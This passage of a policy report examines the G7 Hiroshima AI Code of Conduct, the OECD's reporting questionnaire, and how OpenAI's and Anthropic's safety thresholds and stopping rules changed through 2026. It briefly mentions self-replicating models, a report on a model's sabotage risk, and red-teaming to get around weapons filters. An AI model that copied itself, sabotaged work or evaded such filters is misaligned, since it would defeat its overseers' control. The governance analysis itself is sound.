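The case that they are empty can draw on an argument that Campos and colleagues make about AI developers in general, not about the Code. They argue that when nobody has stated how much risk is acceptable, developers set the level implicitly through the safeguards they choose, and outsiders can hardly tell what that level is. Applied to the Code, this means that whatever Marram does about its model defines "appropriate mitigation". Campos and colleagues also warn that without a stated limit, risk can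 keep rising as models improve and safeguards fall further behind. A developer could report appropriate measures every year while this happened.

Defenders of the Code can reply that it has to suit many kinds of organisation in many jurisdictions. A fixed biology test, for example, would serve no purpose for a music generator. They can add that precise rules become outdated. Anthropic's early policy included a safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale, and a year later the company conceded that it could not confidently predict that far ahead with its methods.

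The frontier frameworks also contain plenty of loose language. Google conducts its risk management "as appropriate" and calls proportionality central to deciding whether a safeguard is sufficient. To release a model with High capabilities, OpenAI must have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance, in high detail, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment is.

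The Code sets a minimum for whether developers test, so the criticism that it is empty goes too far in that respect. A developer that released an advanced system with no outside testing, or tested it only once, after the launch, would clearly be departing from Action 1, and an outsider who knew the facts could say so. But the Code sets no minimum for how good the testing is or for what must follow when a model fails.

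Proportionality can explain why the G7 did not prescribe one test for everybody. It is a weaker reason for leaving out criteria, since these can also vary between organisations. Campos and colleagues propose that developers state and document their own limit until regulators set one. The G7 could likewise have used Action 1 to ask each organisation to write down, before testing, what result it would consider unacceptable, which a university laboratory could do in a page.

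## Does the Code ask developers to publish a safety framework with thresholds?

The Code asks developers for a risk-management policy but does not ask that it include thresholds. The word "threshold" does not appear in its eight pages, and nothing in them commits a developer to stop at a measured level of risk. Seven months later, in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds and to stop if risk reached them. Some have since loosened their policies, so company practice is now closer to the Code than it was in 2024.

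### A report on each model and a policy for all of them

Two of the eleven actions concern publication. Under Action 3, developers should publish a transparency report on every significant new release. Under Action 5, they should "develop, implement and disclose" standing policies on governance and risk management. Frontier companies divide their documents in much the same way, with a system card for each model and a frontier safety framework for the whole company.

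A reader needs both a published policy and test results to judge whether a company kept its commitments. For example, a system card might show that twelve out of twenty novices planned a dangerous experiment correctly with a new model's help. If the company has no published policy, the reader may be alarmed but cannot tell whether the company broke a commitment by releasing the model. If the company has published only a policy, with a limit of five novices in twenty, the reader cannot tell whether the model exceeded that limit.

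Action 3 is the more specific of the two. Besides test results, the G7 wanted these reports to discuss a model's effects on fairness and privacy, in terms clear enough for deployers and users to interpret what the model produces. It also wanted the results of red-teaming that evaluates a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". Evaluating that fitness requires somebody to have decided what makes a model fit for release, and the policy under Action 5 is the obvious place to record the decision.

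### What an Action 5 policy contains

Under Action 5, organisations "are expected to" establish and disclose their governance policies, a firmer phrase than most of the G7's wording. The policies should include processes for identifying, assessing, preventing and addressing risks, and make clear who is accountable. Organisations should update them regularly and train staff in their duties. Action 5 describes only one specific kind of policy, a privacy policy covering personal data, users' prompts and the system's outputs.

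Action 5 doesn't ask a developer to name its most severe risks, the level of model capability at which it would act, or the steps it would take. It also doesn't specify who should see the policy, so a developer could show it only to large customers and argue that it had been "disclosed". Action 3, by contrast, calls for public reports.

Marram, the invented company whose model can help amateurs grow a dangerous virus, could meet Action 5 quite easily. Its policy might provide for a risk committee that meets every quarter, a named manager for each product, an annual training course, a review each January and a privacy notice. These measures would be useful, but Marram could follow all of them and still release the model.

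The best defence of Action 5 is that it was never meant to serve as a frontier safety framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, reports in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* that many developers have a comprehensive policy for a broad range of risks and add a frontier framework for a few extreme ones. A risk belongs in the frontier framework if the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, the harm would be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could happen too fast to stop or be impossible to undo.

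The extra layer usually has two thresholds. Crossing the first triggers safeguards, and the second sets how low the remaining risk must be to deploy the model or continue training it.

Action 5 asks developers for a comprehensive policy covering "the range of risks associated with AI systems". Many of those risks, such as a leaked medical record or a hiring tool that favours men, don't need a capability threshold. But the G7's list under Action 1 also includes nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves, and the Code doesn't ask for a separate policy for them.

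### "Substantial risks" in the preamble

The closest thing to a stopping rule is in the preamble, where the G7 called it "not acceptable" to develop or deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks". This covers development as well as deployment, as a real stopping rule would. It also makes no exception for a developer whose competitors are pressing ahead, though some company policies now include one.

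But the developer decides which risks are substantial, and the G7 did not connect the warning to the tests under Action 1. The warning also concerns "ways" of developing and deploying systems, so a developer can respond to a bad result by changing its methods, for example by adding a filter, and then continue. An outsider could invoke the warning against a company that knowingly supplied a terrorist group, but it is little help in the usual dispute, where competent people disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release.

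### What companies promised in Seoul

The signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May 2024 agreed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text.

In the opening paragraphs, the companies also affirm a list of "current best practices" that covers the same eight subjects as the 2023 White House commitments, which the G7 had used to build most of the Code. In Seoul, the companies started from these practices and added the safety framework.

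| Part of the policy | Action 5 of the Code | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | The range of risks associated with AI systems | Severe risks from frontier models |
| Thresholds | None | Companies set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain their choice and give examples |
| Monitoring | Processes to identify and assess risks | Companies check whether a model has crossed a threshold and how close it is |
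| Planned responses | Processes to "prevent, and address risks" | Companies set out what they will do at a threshold, and continue only if the remaining risk would stay below it |
| Not developing or deploying | None (the preamble warns against "substantial risks") | Companies will not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds |
| Accountability | Governance processes and staff training | Named roles, sufficient resources and continuous review |
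| Publication | Organisations "disclose" their policies | Companies publish, except where this would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information; governments and other trusted parties may see more |
| Role of outsiders | None | Companies explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" |
| Changes | Regular updates | Companies may change their approach but must publish their reasons |

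The most important difference is that a Seoul signatory has to write down the limit before it knows how its next model will perform, while under Action 5 a developer can see the results first and then decide what they mean. Under the Seoul commitments, it also "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed the limit.

The Seoul text also has weaknesses. Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its government only "as appropriate", and could set them so high that no model ever reaches them. Companies can define thresholds by capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, which makes companies hard to compare. METR's count also showed that only some companies had published frameworks.

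The commitments are also narrower than Action 5, because a company could meet all of them without publishing anything about how it handles personal data.

### The OECD's separate work on thresholds

The UK government announced that 27 countries at the same summit had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. The OECD then ran a public consultation on such thresholds from 26 July to 1 October 2024 and an expert survey from mid-September to mid-October. The pilot of the reporting framework ran during much of the same period.

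Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, reported the results the following August. The team, which included OECD staff, invited 379 experts, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's own network and 111 were other AI researchers. In all, 166 took part, although not all of them answered every question. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Some of the average scores were:

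| Statement, shortened | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Capability thresholds should indicate when a model needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
| It is unclear which safeguards would be adequate | 1.13 |
| Companies should pause if a model crosses a capability threshold and they cannot add adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
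| Companies should make it public when a model crosses a threshold | 0.81 |
| Capability thresholds should determine whether development pauses | 0.50 |
| Crossing a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Experts' support for thresholds fell as the response to crossing them became more drastic. They wanted outsiders to be able to check thresholds and wanted a dangerous result to lead to more safeguards, but they only weakly supported using capability thresholds to decide on a pause, and they disagreed about that statement more than almost any other. They were much more willing to pause at what the survey called red lines, abilities that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards, and pausing there scored 1.27.

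Experts in the private sector were more reluctant than the others to involve outsiders. Their average score was 0.50, compared with 1.33 for everyone else, on whether a company should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold. Only about a fifth of the experts worked in the private sector, so this comparison rests on a small number of people.

The survey is better evidence of what kind of thresholds experts want than of whether they want thresholds at all. Schuett and colleagues did not ask directly whether thresholds were appropriate, and acknowledge that their questions may have implied they were. Some participants doubted this. One of the 45 people in the public consultation objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability" of harm.

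The same difficulty came up in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, where the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute brought developers together with people from the nuclear and aviation industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account on the OECD's website, reports that some participants doubted AI developers could set the kind of numerical limits those industries use. Frontier models keep changing, have many uses and offer only a short record of accidents to learn from. Others replied that nuclear power had also been new when people began to discuss its thresholds.

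Participants also found it hard to translate between capability and risk. A test may show that a model answers questions about viruses as well as a specialist does, but it does not show how much more likely an epidemic has become. Even with a reliable estimate, somebody would still have to make a value judgement about how much risk is tolerable. The organisers' list of open questions included what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

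### Why the reporting framework has no thresholds

The OECD opened the reporting framework in the same month as the Paris discussion and six months before it published survey results. Experts disagreed about how to set thresholds and what should happen when one is crossed. In those circumstances, an intergovernmental body could hardly have prescribed a level for every organisation, especially in a voluntary form.

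That explains why there is no common threshold, but the OECD could still have asked each organisation whether it had set any thresholds, how it had chosen them and whether a model had crossed one in the past year. These questions didn't require agreement on the right level. The Seoul signatories had already promised to publish most of this information, and experts in the OECD's survey favoured disclosure when a model crosses a threshold.

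More likely, the OECD designed the form to follow the Code, which has no thresholds, and to suit organisations that will never build a frontier model. If so, the omission stems more from what the G7 wrote in 2023 than from what experts said in 2024. This is an inference from the timing and the texts.

### How OpenAI's thresholds changed

While the OECD was studying thresholds, the companies that had them began to revise them. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced its levels to two, High and Critical, and removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It planned to handle persuasion in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse. The Code lists disinformation as a risk, so in this respect it is now broader than OpenAI's framework.

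OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new version, OpenAI would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, or a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar.

The second change reflects a choice between two baselines described by the Frontier Model Forum. A developer can compare its model with a fixed point in the past, such as the tools available in 2021, or it can assess how much risk the model adds to what is already on the market. If the baseline is fixed, a careful developer may have to hold back while careless ones carry on. A baseline that moves with the market can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep". If five companies in turn each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully claim to have added little risk, although the fifth model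 may be far more dangerous than anything available at the start.

Even so, OpenAI's thresholds had practical effects in 2026. Its framework defined a model as Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. After warning about Astra in August, OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical definition, the first model to do so, and needed stronger safeguards.

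The definition and the required response had been public for more than a year, so outsiders knew what OpenAI was supposed to do next. Nothing in Action 5 would have given them that information. But a company can also rewrite its thresholds just as they begin to matter. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was already revising the framework by 18 August.

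### Anthropic's change of approach

Anthropic made a bigger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original 2023 version committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, no longer includes that commitment. According to Anthropic, the overall danger depends on every developer, and if a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

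The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still contains capability thresholds, but the most demanding safeguards are among the recommendations, and Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its existing protections, such as filters on dangerous requests. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation.

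Two new kinds of document partly replace the old commitments:

- **The Frontier Safety Roadmap** contains public goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". One goal, set in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027, was to find ways around the company's own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bounty programme together. In Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company marked this as completed on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.
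- **Risk Reports** appear every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which covers one model, a Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones. It has to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with competitors, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report.

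An appendix still contains a conditional stopping rule. Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay them if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Both conditions apply only to "highly capable" models, which the company defines as those that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, so a model dangerous only in biology would trigger neither.

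Anthropic has had trouble settling on even that threshold. Under the previous policy, the test was whether a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this level, but added that this was becoming harder to judge confidently and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the test with a much higher threshold, roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic clarified the new threshold in April and revised it again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

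### Criticism and defence of the new policy

Williams and Freund, researchers at the think tank GovAI, give both sides of the argument in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Their first reaction was negative. They argue that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise would have attracted scrutiny that a candid Risk Report will not. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, while independent review of its Risk Reports is required only in narrow circumstances.

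In the policy's defence, Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but the second also allowed this when a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Thresholds that triggered burdensome requirements also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached one. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and concluded that it was better for the company to be honest about this than to make a promise it would not keep.

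The argument about incentives is good, and the February assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 fits it. But the assessment also fits the critics' suspicion that companies move thresholds when models get close to them. To Anthropic's credit, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model even though it had not conceded that the model had crossed the threshold.

The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul agreement, in which Anthropic agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The agreement lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons. Anthropic published its reasons at length, so on a generous reading it kept to the agreement. But on that reading, any signatory can drop the stopping rule by publishing its reasons, which makes the rule much weaker than it looks in the table above.

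### How much closer company practice is to the Code

Anthropic's policy on when to stop is now much closer to the Code. Outside the two cases in the appendix, the company decides for itself when a risk is too high, as any developer does under the preamble's phrase "substantial risks". METR counted the policies with halting conditions before this change.

In other respects, the companies' frameworks still differ widely from the Code. Anthropic has described in advance the abilities that concern it. It must also disclose each redaction and publish a Risk Report at least every six months, so an outsider could tell if it missed a deadline. Action 5 sets no reporting interval, describes no dangerous abilities and doesn't require developers to explain why a model's benefits justify its risks. OpenAI's framework differs from the Code even more, because specific requirements apply once a model reaches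 the Critical threshold. Both companies also publish separate documents for their legal duties, such as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026).

The most recent pause was based on judgement rather than a threshold. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay is six weeks, but that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend it if he is "not satisfied" with progress on safety and security by January. The announcement came amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

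Defenders of flexible policies can fairly cite this delay as a costly precaution that no fixed rule required. But nobody outside Anthropic could have insisted on it or can tell how much progress would be enough to end it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes to formalise such voluntary steps over time. Until he does, a developer with only an Action 5 policy could make the same announcement, and outsiders would have about as much basis for holding it to its word.

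## How did the OECD turn the Code into a questionnaire?

The OECD turned the Code's eleven actions into 39 questions, most of them open-ended, and let almost any organisation working with AI answer them. The questions touch on all eleven actions, but they omit the specific dangers the G7 had named, such as biological weapons and self-replicating models.

### From the G7's request to the launch

The G7 had promised in the Code's preamble to propose monitoring tools that would help organisations "stay accountable". The work began in 2024 under Italy's presidency, when the G7's working group of digital officials asked the OECD to find a suitable mechanism. The working group oversaw the drafting of the questionnaire, and the G7 kept control of revisions.

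Seventeen organisations joined a task force that advised on the form, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. They included the frontier developers Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Among the other members were Amazon's cloud business, the Japanese firms NEC and NTT, the Italian defence company Leonardo, France's national measurement laboratory and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Companies that would later fill in the form helped to shape it. They knew which questions a developer could answer in public, but they also had an interest in keeping those questions comfortable. It is unclear which members proposed or opposed particular questions.

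The pilot opened on 9 July 2024 according to the UK government's website, or on 19 July according to the OECD, and ran until 6 September. Participants came from ten countries, five of them outside the G7. None came from France or from Italy, which was running the process. The G7 kept the answers confidential so that participants would be candid.

The OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) summarises the feedback from the twenty participants. They liked the draft's broad coverage and its close match with the Code, but they also wanted changes, only some of which appear in version 1:

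| What participants wanted | How many | Version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer repetitive questions | 14 | Some overlap remains |
| More flexible formatting, such as links | 13 | Respondents can add links and attach files |
| Clearer instructions, with word limits and examples | 12 | No word limits |
| Explanations of terms such as "advanced AI systems" and "unreasonable risks" | 9 | No definitions on the form |
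| Closer alignment with other voluntary schemes, including the Seoul commitments | 6 | No question about thresholds |
| More information about how the answers would be used | 6 | Rules state that the OECD publishes every report in full |

Questions 2a and 2h overlap. Question 2a is about addressing "risks and vulnerabilities across the AI lifecycle", and 2h is about addressing vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse across the same lifecycle. A sample report that the OECD (2025) put through the online form the day before the launch contains placeholder Latin text instead of example answers.

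Of the participants' requests, alignment with the Seoul commitments was the most likely to bring thresholds into the form. At least seven of the companies on the task force, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had promised in Seoul to set thresholds. But the participants who asked for alignment wanted less work rather than tougher questions, and the Italian presidency treated the request the same way. Its plan for the rest of 2024, published by the UK government, was to compare the draft with other reporting schemes, remove duplication and keep the text aligned with the Code. This could shorten the form but would not add thresholds, which the Code lacks.

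In October 2024 the G7's digital ministers hoped to have the framework ready by the end of the year, but the OECD launched version 1 in February 2025, in connection with the AI Action Summit in Paris.

### Seven sections and 39 questions

The blank form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, is divided by subject instead of going through the Code action by action. Each section heading lists the actions it covers:

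| Section of the form | Actions of the Code | Questions | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 | Defining risks, testing, metrics, outside experts |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 | Acting on test results, data quality, copyright, privacy, security |
| 3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 | Public reports on systems, privacy policies, sources of training data |
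| 4. Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 | Risk policies, staff training, recording and sharing incidents |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 7, 10 | 2 | Telling users that they are dealing with AI, watermarks |
| 6. Research and investment in safety and societal risks | 1, 7, 8 | 4 | Research on safety, bias, provenance and environmental risks |
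| 7. Advancing human and global interests | 9 | 4 | Social benefits, digital education, the UN's development goals |

Action 10, on technical standards, appears in five section headings, while Actions 3, 8 and 9 appear in one each. The headings are only a rough guide to what each section covers. For example, the Code puts rewards for outsiders who report flaws under Action 2, but the OECD asks about them in Section 1, whose heading does not list that action.

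The form takes more work than the count of 39 suggests, because many of the numbered questions contain several separate ones, for a total of about sixty. Question 2g alone contains eight, on subjects from access to model weights to the detection of insider threats, all to be answered in a single box. The OECD nevertheless estimates that the form takes three to four hours, depending on how easily an organisation can gather the information.

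Only one question, on whether an organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks, can be answered with just a yes or no. Almost everything else is free text. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* that there is no page limit or set format, and that organisations decide whether to write about particular models, company-wide practice or both.

The OECD can request extra submissions between the annual reports, but developers do not have to submit one when they release a new model. A frontier developer might release several models in a year, so a description of its testing that was accurate in April could be well out of date by December.

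### Questions about finding risks

The first of the two practices, looking for risks across the lifecycle, appears mainly in questions 1a to 1c, 2a and 2b.

Question 1a is about how an organisation defines or classifies types of risk, "such as unreasonable risks". In the Code, that phrase sets a standard, though a vague one, because testing and mitigation should ensure that systems do not pose such risks. The form leaves each organisation to define the term. This could be an improvement, since an organisation that takes the question seriously has to write down what it would consider unacceptable, which the G7 never asked for. But because the question is about how organisations "define and/or classify" risks, an organisation can answer it by simply sorting its risks into low, medium and high.

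Question 1b covers the practices an organisation uses to identify "vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse, throughout the AI lifecycle". The four items come from Action 2 of the Code, which lists them as things to monitor after deployment. The OECD extended them to every stage, so a developer can also report, for example, on misuse by its own staff before a launch or on a vulnerability found during training.

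The OECD left the Code's "several checkpoints" out of the form. The form includes questions about how often an organisation reviews its security measures and updates its public reports, but not about how often it tests for dangerous capabilities.

Question 1c is the closest the form comes to covering the decision to release a system. In it, organisations describe how they test a system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage", a phrase from Action 3, whether by red-teaming or by other means. In question 3a, they state whether their public documents include the results. Neither question covers what counts as fit, who decides, or whether a system has ever failed.

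Of the last two questions, 2a covers the steps an organisation takes to address risks, and 2b is "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?" A company with a frontier safety framework could use 2b to explain which test results lead to which safeguards, but a company without one could answer just as completely by writing that it passes the results to its engineers.

Marram, the invented company with the dangerous biology model, could easily answer these questions. It could report that it ranks risks on a five-point scale and considers a risk unreasonable when it outweighs the benefits. It could add that its own staff and an outside firm attack each model before release, a committee reviews the findings, and engineers fix the weaknesses in order of severity. Even if all of this were true, a reader would learn that Marram has a process, but not whether it tested for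 help with biological weapons, how the model performed, or what result would have delayed the launch.

### Questions about publishing a policy

The relevant questions for the second practice are 3a, 4a and 4c. Question 3a, on reports about individual systems, is the most detailed question on transparency, with follow-ups on how often an organisation updates these reports, how they reflect major releases and what they contain. For the contents, respondents can choose from a list that includes evaluation results, red-teaming results, effects on fairness and privacy, and performance limitations. Most of the list comes from Action 3. Because the items are specific, a reader can check the published reports for each item selected, such as red-teaming results.

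The questions on company-wide policy are much looser. Question 4a first asks how the organisation has embedded AI risk management in its governance framework, which assumes that it has done so. The second half is better. It asks "When and under what circumstances are policies updated?" and so also covers what prompts a change, while the Code says only that organisations should update their policies regularly. OpenAI or Anthropic could naturally use this question to explain why it had rewritten its thresholds.

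In question 4c, the OECD asks whether an organisation communicates its risk-management policies and practices "with users and/or the public", and if so, how. The OECD thus turned Action 5's expectation of disclosure into a question that organisations can validly answer "no". Respondents do not have to supply the policy or a link to it.

Filling in the form is still a kind of disclosure. A company that has never published anything about its AI risk management has to describe its arrangements to answer 4a, and the OECD puts the answer online. This adds little for a frontier developer with a long public framework, but for a telecoms company or a small software firm it may be the first public account of its policy. The answer describes current practice and does not commit the company to act, so the company can change it in the next annual report without breaking a promise.

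### What the OECD left out and what it added

The OECD's biggest omission is the G7's list of risks. None of the 39 questions mentions weapons, offensive hacking, control of physical systems or self-replicating models. Cybersecurity appears only as protection for the organisation itself, so a company could describe its firewalls without saying whether its model can break into a hospital's network.

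The form covers the social risks better, mentioning bias, privacy, disinformation and human rights by name. The entry on chain reactions is covered, at most, by a question about working with others on "systemic risks", a term that is no better defined than it was in the Code. The form therefore keeps much of what the G7 had added to the White House list, or had taken from that list's section on societal harm, and drops the parts closest to frontier safety. A developer can still write about biological weapons under 1a or 1b, but has to raise the subject itself.

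Some smaller requirements also disappeared. The Code's passage on traceability has no equivalent question. The G7 wrote that testing "should take place in secure environments", while the OECD asks when, "if at all", testing takes place in such environments. On the blank form, question 2h ends with a part about misuse and the period after deployment, which is missing from the OECD's sample report.

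The form has no question about thresholds, about whether the organisation has a rule for stopping development, or about whether it has ever held back a system. It also has no counterpart to the preamble's warning against "substantial risks". The OECD later added a question about thresholds in version 2.0.

The additions are mostly about evidence and data. In question 1e, the OECD asks whether an organisation uses quantitative or qualitative metrics to evaluate risk, "and if yes, with what caveats?" The Code does not mention metrics. This is a good question, because a test score can easily mislead. A company might report that its model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, and add that it tested only in English, or only with undisguised requests. But companies can answer without giving their scores. The question also shares a box with two that are much easier to answer, on channels for reporting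 flaws and on rewards for doing so.

The Code encourages developers to share incident reports. In question 1d, the OECD also asks whether an organisation uses such reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. The Code mentions transparency about data only in passing, but the OECD asks for information in question 3d about the sources of training data and about data annotation, the work people do to label data for training.

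Turning the Code's instructions into questions also makes it harder for developers to leave a subject out, as they could in a blog post. Respondents must answer every question, so a developer that uses no outside experts has to say so in question 1f or give an answer vague enough to hide it. Under the Code alone, it would never have had to address the point.

### Who can fill in the form

An organisation can take part if it is based in an OECD member country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group) or a country that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. When the form opened, China met none of these conditions, so organisations based there, including several leading developers, could not take part.

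Those conditions concern location. None depends on how capable an organisation's systems are, how much computing power it uses or whether it trains models at all. The form's full title still refers to organisations developing advanced AI systems, which in the Code meant "the most advanced AI systems", but the blank form doesn't define the term. According to Bogen and colleagues, the OECD treats as advanced any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This would cover a spam filter. They also report that the form is open to organisations that deploy such systems as well as those that develop them.

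*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) draws on interviews with people from 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, most of whom had written their organisation's answers. Some interviewees thought the form's vagueness allowed more organisations to join. The broad definition covered small language models, models that others had released with downloadable weights, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before it answers. A firm that connects someone else's model to a company's handbook could therefore take part on the same terms as the model's developer.

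The OECD had opened the form to a wide range of organisations but kept the old description of whom it was for, and not everyone read it so broadly. The day before the first deadline, Business at OECD (2025), which represents companies at the organisation, welcomed it as aimed "specifically at organizations developing the most advanced AI systems". Bogen and colleagues also found specialised firms that saw it mainly as a forum for the makers of large general-purpose models and were unsure whether it was meant for firms like theirs.

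### Why the questions are so open

The OECD's explanations are mostly about reach and convenience. Its *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* (2025) emphasises compatibility with other risk management systems, so that companies do not have to report the same things repeatedly. Free text helps because a company can reuse what it has written for another scheme. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* calls the inclusion of such different organisations a strength. The OECD also hopes that they will learn from one another, which is more likely if a small firm can see how a large one handles the same problem.

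Another reason to ask open questions is that the answers are published. Anyone can read them, including people who would like to steal a model, and the OECD tells respondents to leave out confidential data. If a company were required to say exactly how it protects its weights, it would have to either create a security risk or refuse to answer. An open question lets the company decide how much it can safely reveal.

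However, open questions are poorly suited to providing the "comparable information" that the OECD had also promised. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a guest article on the OECD's website, notes that too much flexibility weakens comparison, while too much standardisation may put organisations off. The flexibility also caused trouble for the people Ema and colleagues interviewed, who found the purpose of some questions unclear and did not know how much detail to give. Companies that both build and use AI were unsure which role to write about.

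The wording also causes problems. Eighteen of the 39 questions are phrased so that a respondent could answer yes or no. Bogen and colleagues argue that questions of the type "Does your organization do X?" encouraged companies to confirm that a practice existed without describing it, especially on accountability and the handling of risk. Most of the questions on lifecycle risk begin with "how" or "what", so an organisation has to describe something, but it can answer in terms so general that every careful company sounds much the same.

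The variety of organisations reporting partly explains this. A question about whether an AI system could help someone make nerve agents would be irrelevant to Fayston Preparatory School, which was among the first to report, and many such questions would probably have deterred smaller organisations. But the OECD could have kept the 39 questions and added a short section on severe risks for developers of large general-purpose models, which everyone else could have skipped.

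## What did organisations report in the first round?

Twenty-five organisations reported in 2025. They included five developers with capability thresholds in their own policies, several Japanese telecoms groups, a Korean school and three firms with fewer than ten employees. The form has no question about thresholds or stopping rules, but OpenAI, Google and Microsoft wrote about thresholds, and OpenAI and Microsoft also described when they would stop. Anthropic mostly answered by referring readers to its website.

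### Why the published counts differ

Published counts for the first round range from 17 to 25, mainly because people counted on different dates. The OECD's online register gives a date for every report, which makes it possible to reconcile the figures:

| Reports | Date of the latest | New since the previous count | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 23 April 2025 | The first group | The OECD's first announcement |
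| 20 | 28 May | TELUS Digital | The OECD's analysis of September 2025 |
| 24 | 18 November | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA | The study by Bogen and colleagues |
| 25 | 29 December | Infosys | The OECD's total for the first round |

*Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the civil society group CAIDP, gives the lowest figure and lists 17 organisations as publishing on 22 April. The register lists 17 reports dated 18 April or earlier, so CAIDP probably counted before Fujitsu and Rakuten appeared. The OECD's announcement has 20 entries for 19 organisations because Rakuten appears twice.

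The OECD has since written that its 2025 analysis covered all 25 reports, but the analysis came out on 25 September, before five of them existed. Amazon's report was one of the five, so the OECD's findings about frontier developers do not draw on it.

Fourteen reports are dated on or before the first deadline, 15 April, and five more followed within eight days. Only six arrived in the rest of the year.

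### Who reported and who did not

Of the 24 organisations that Bogen and colleagues studied, nine were Japanese and seven American. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. Infosys, the twenty-fifth organisation, is Indian. No organisation based in Britain, France or Italy reported, although all three belong to the G7 and Italy presided over the drafting of the form. Google's report does cover the work of its London-based laboratory, Google DeepMind.

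Eighteen of the 24 organisations were large by the OECD's definition (250 or more employees), three were medium-sized, and three had fewer than ten employees. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, while the rest mixed the two roles or took another approach. Thirteen described practices across the whole organisation, ten combined these with information on particular models, and one focused on models.

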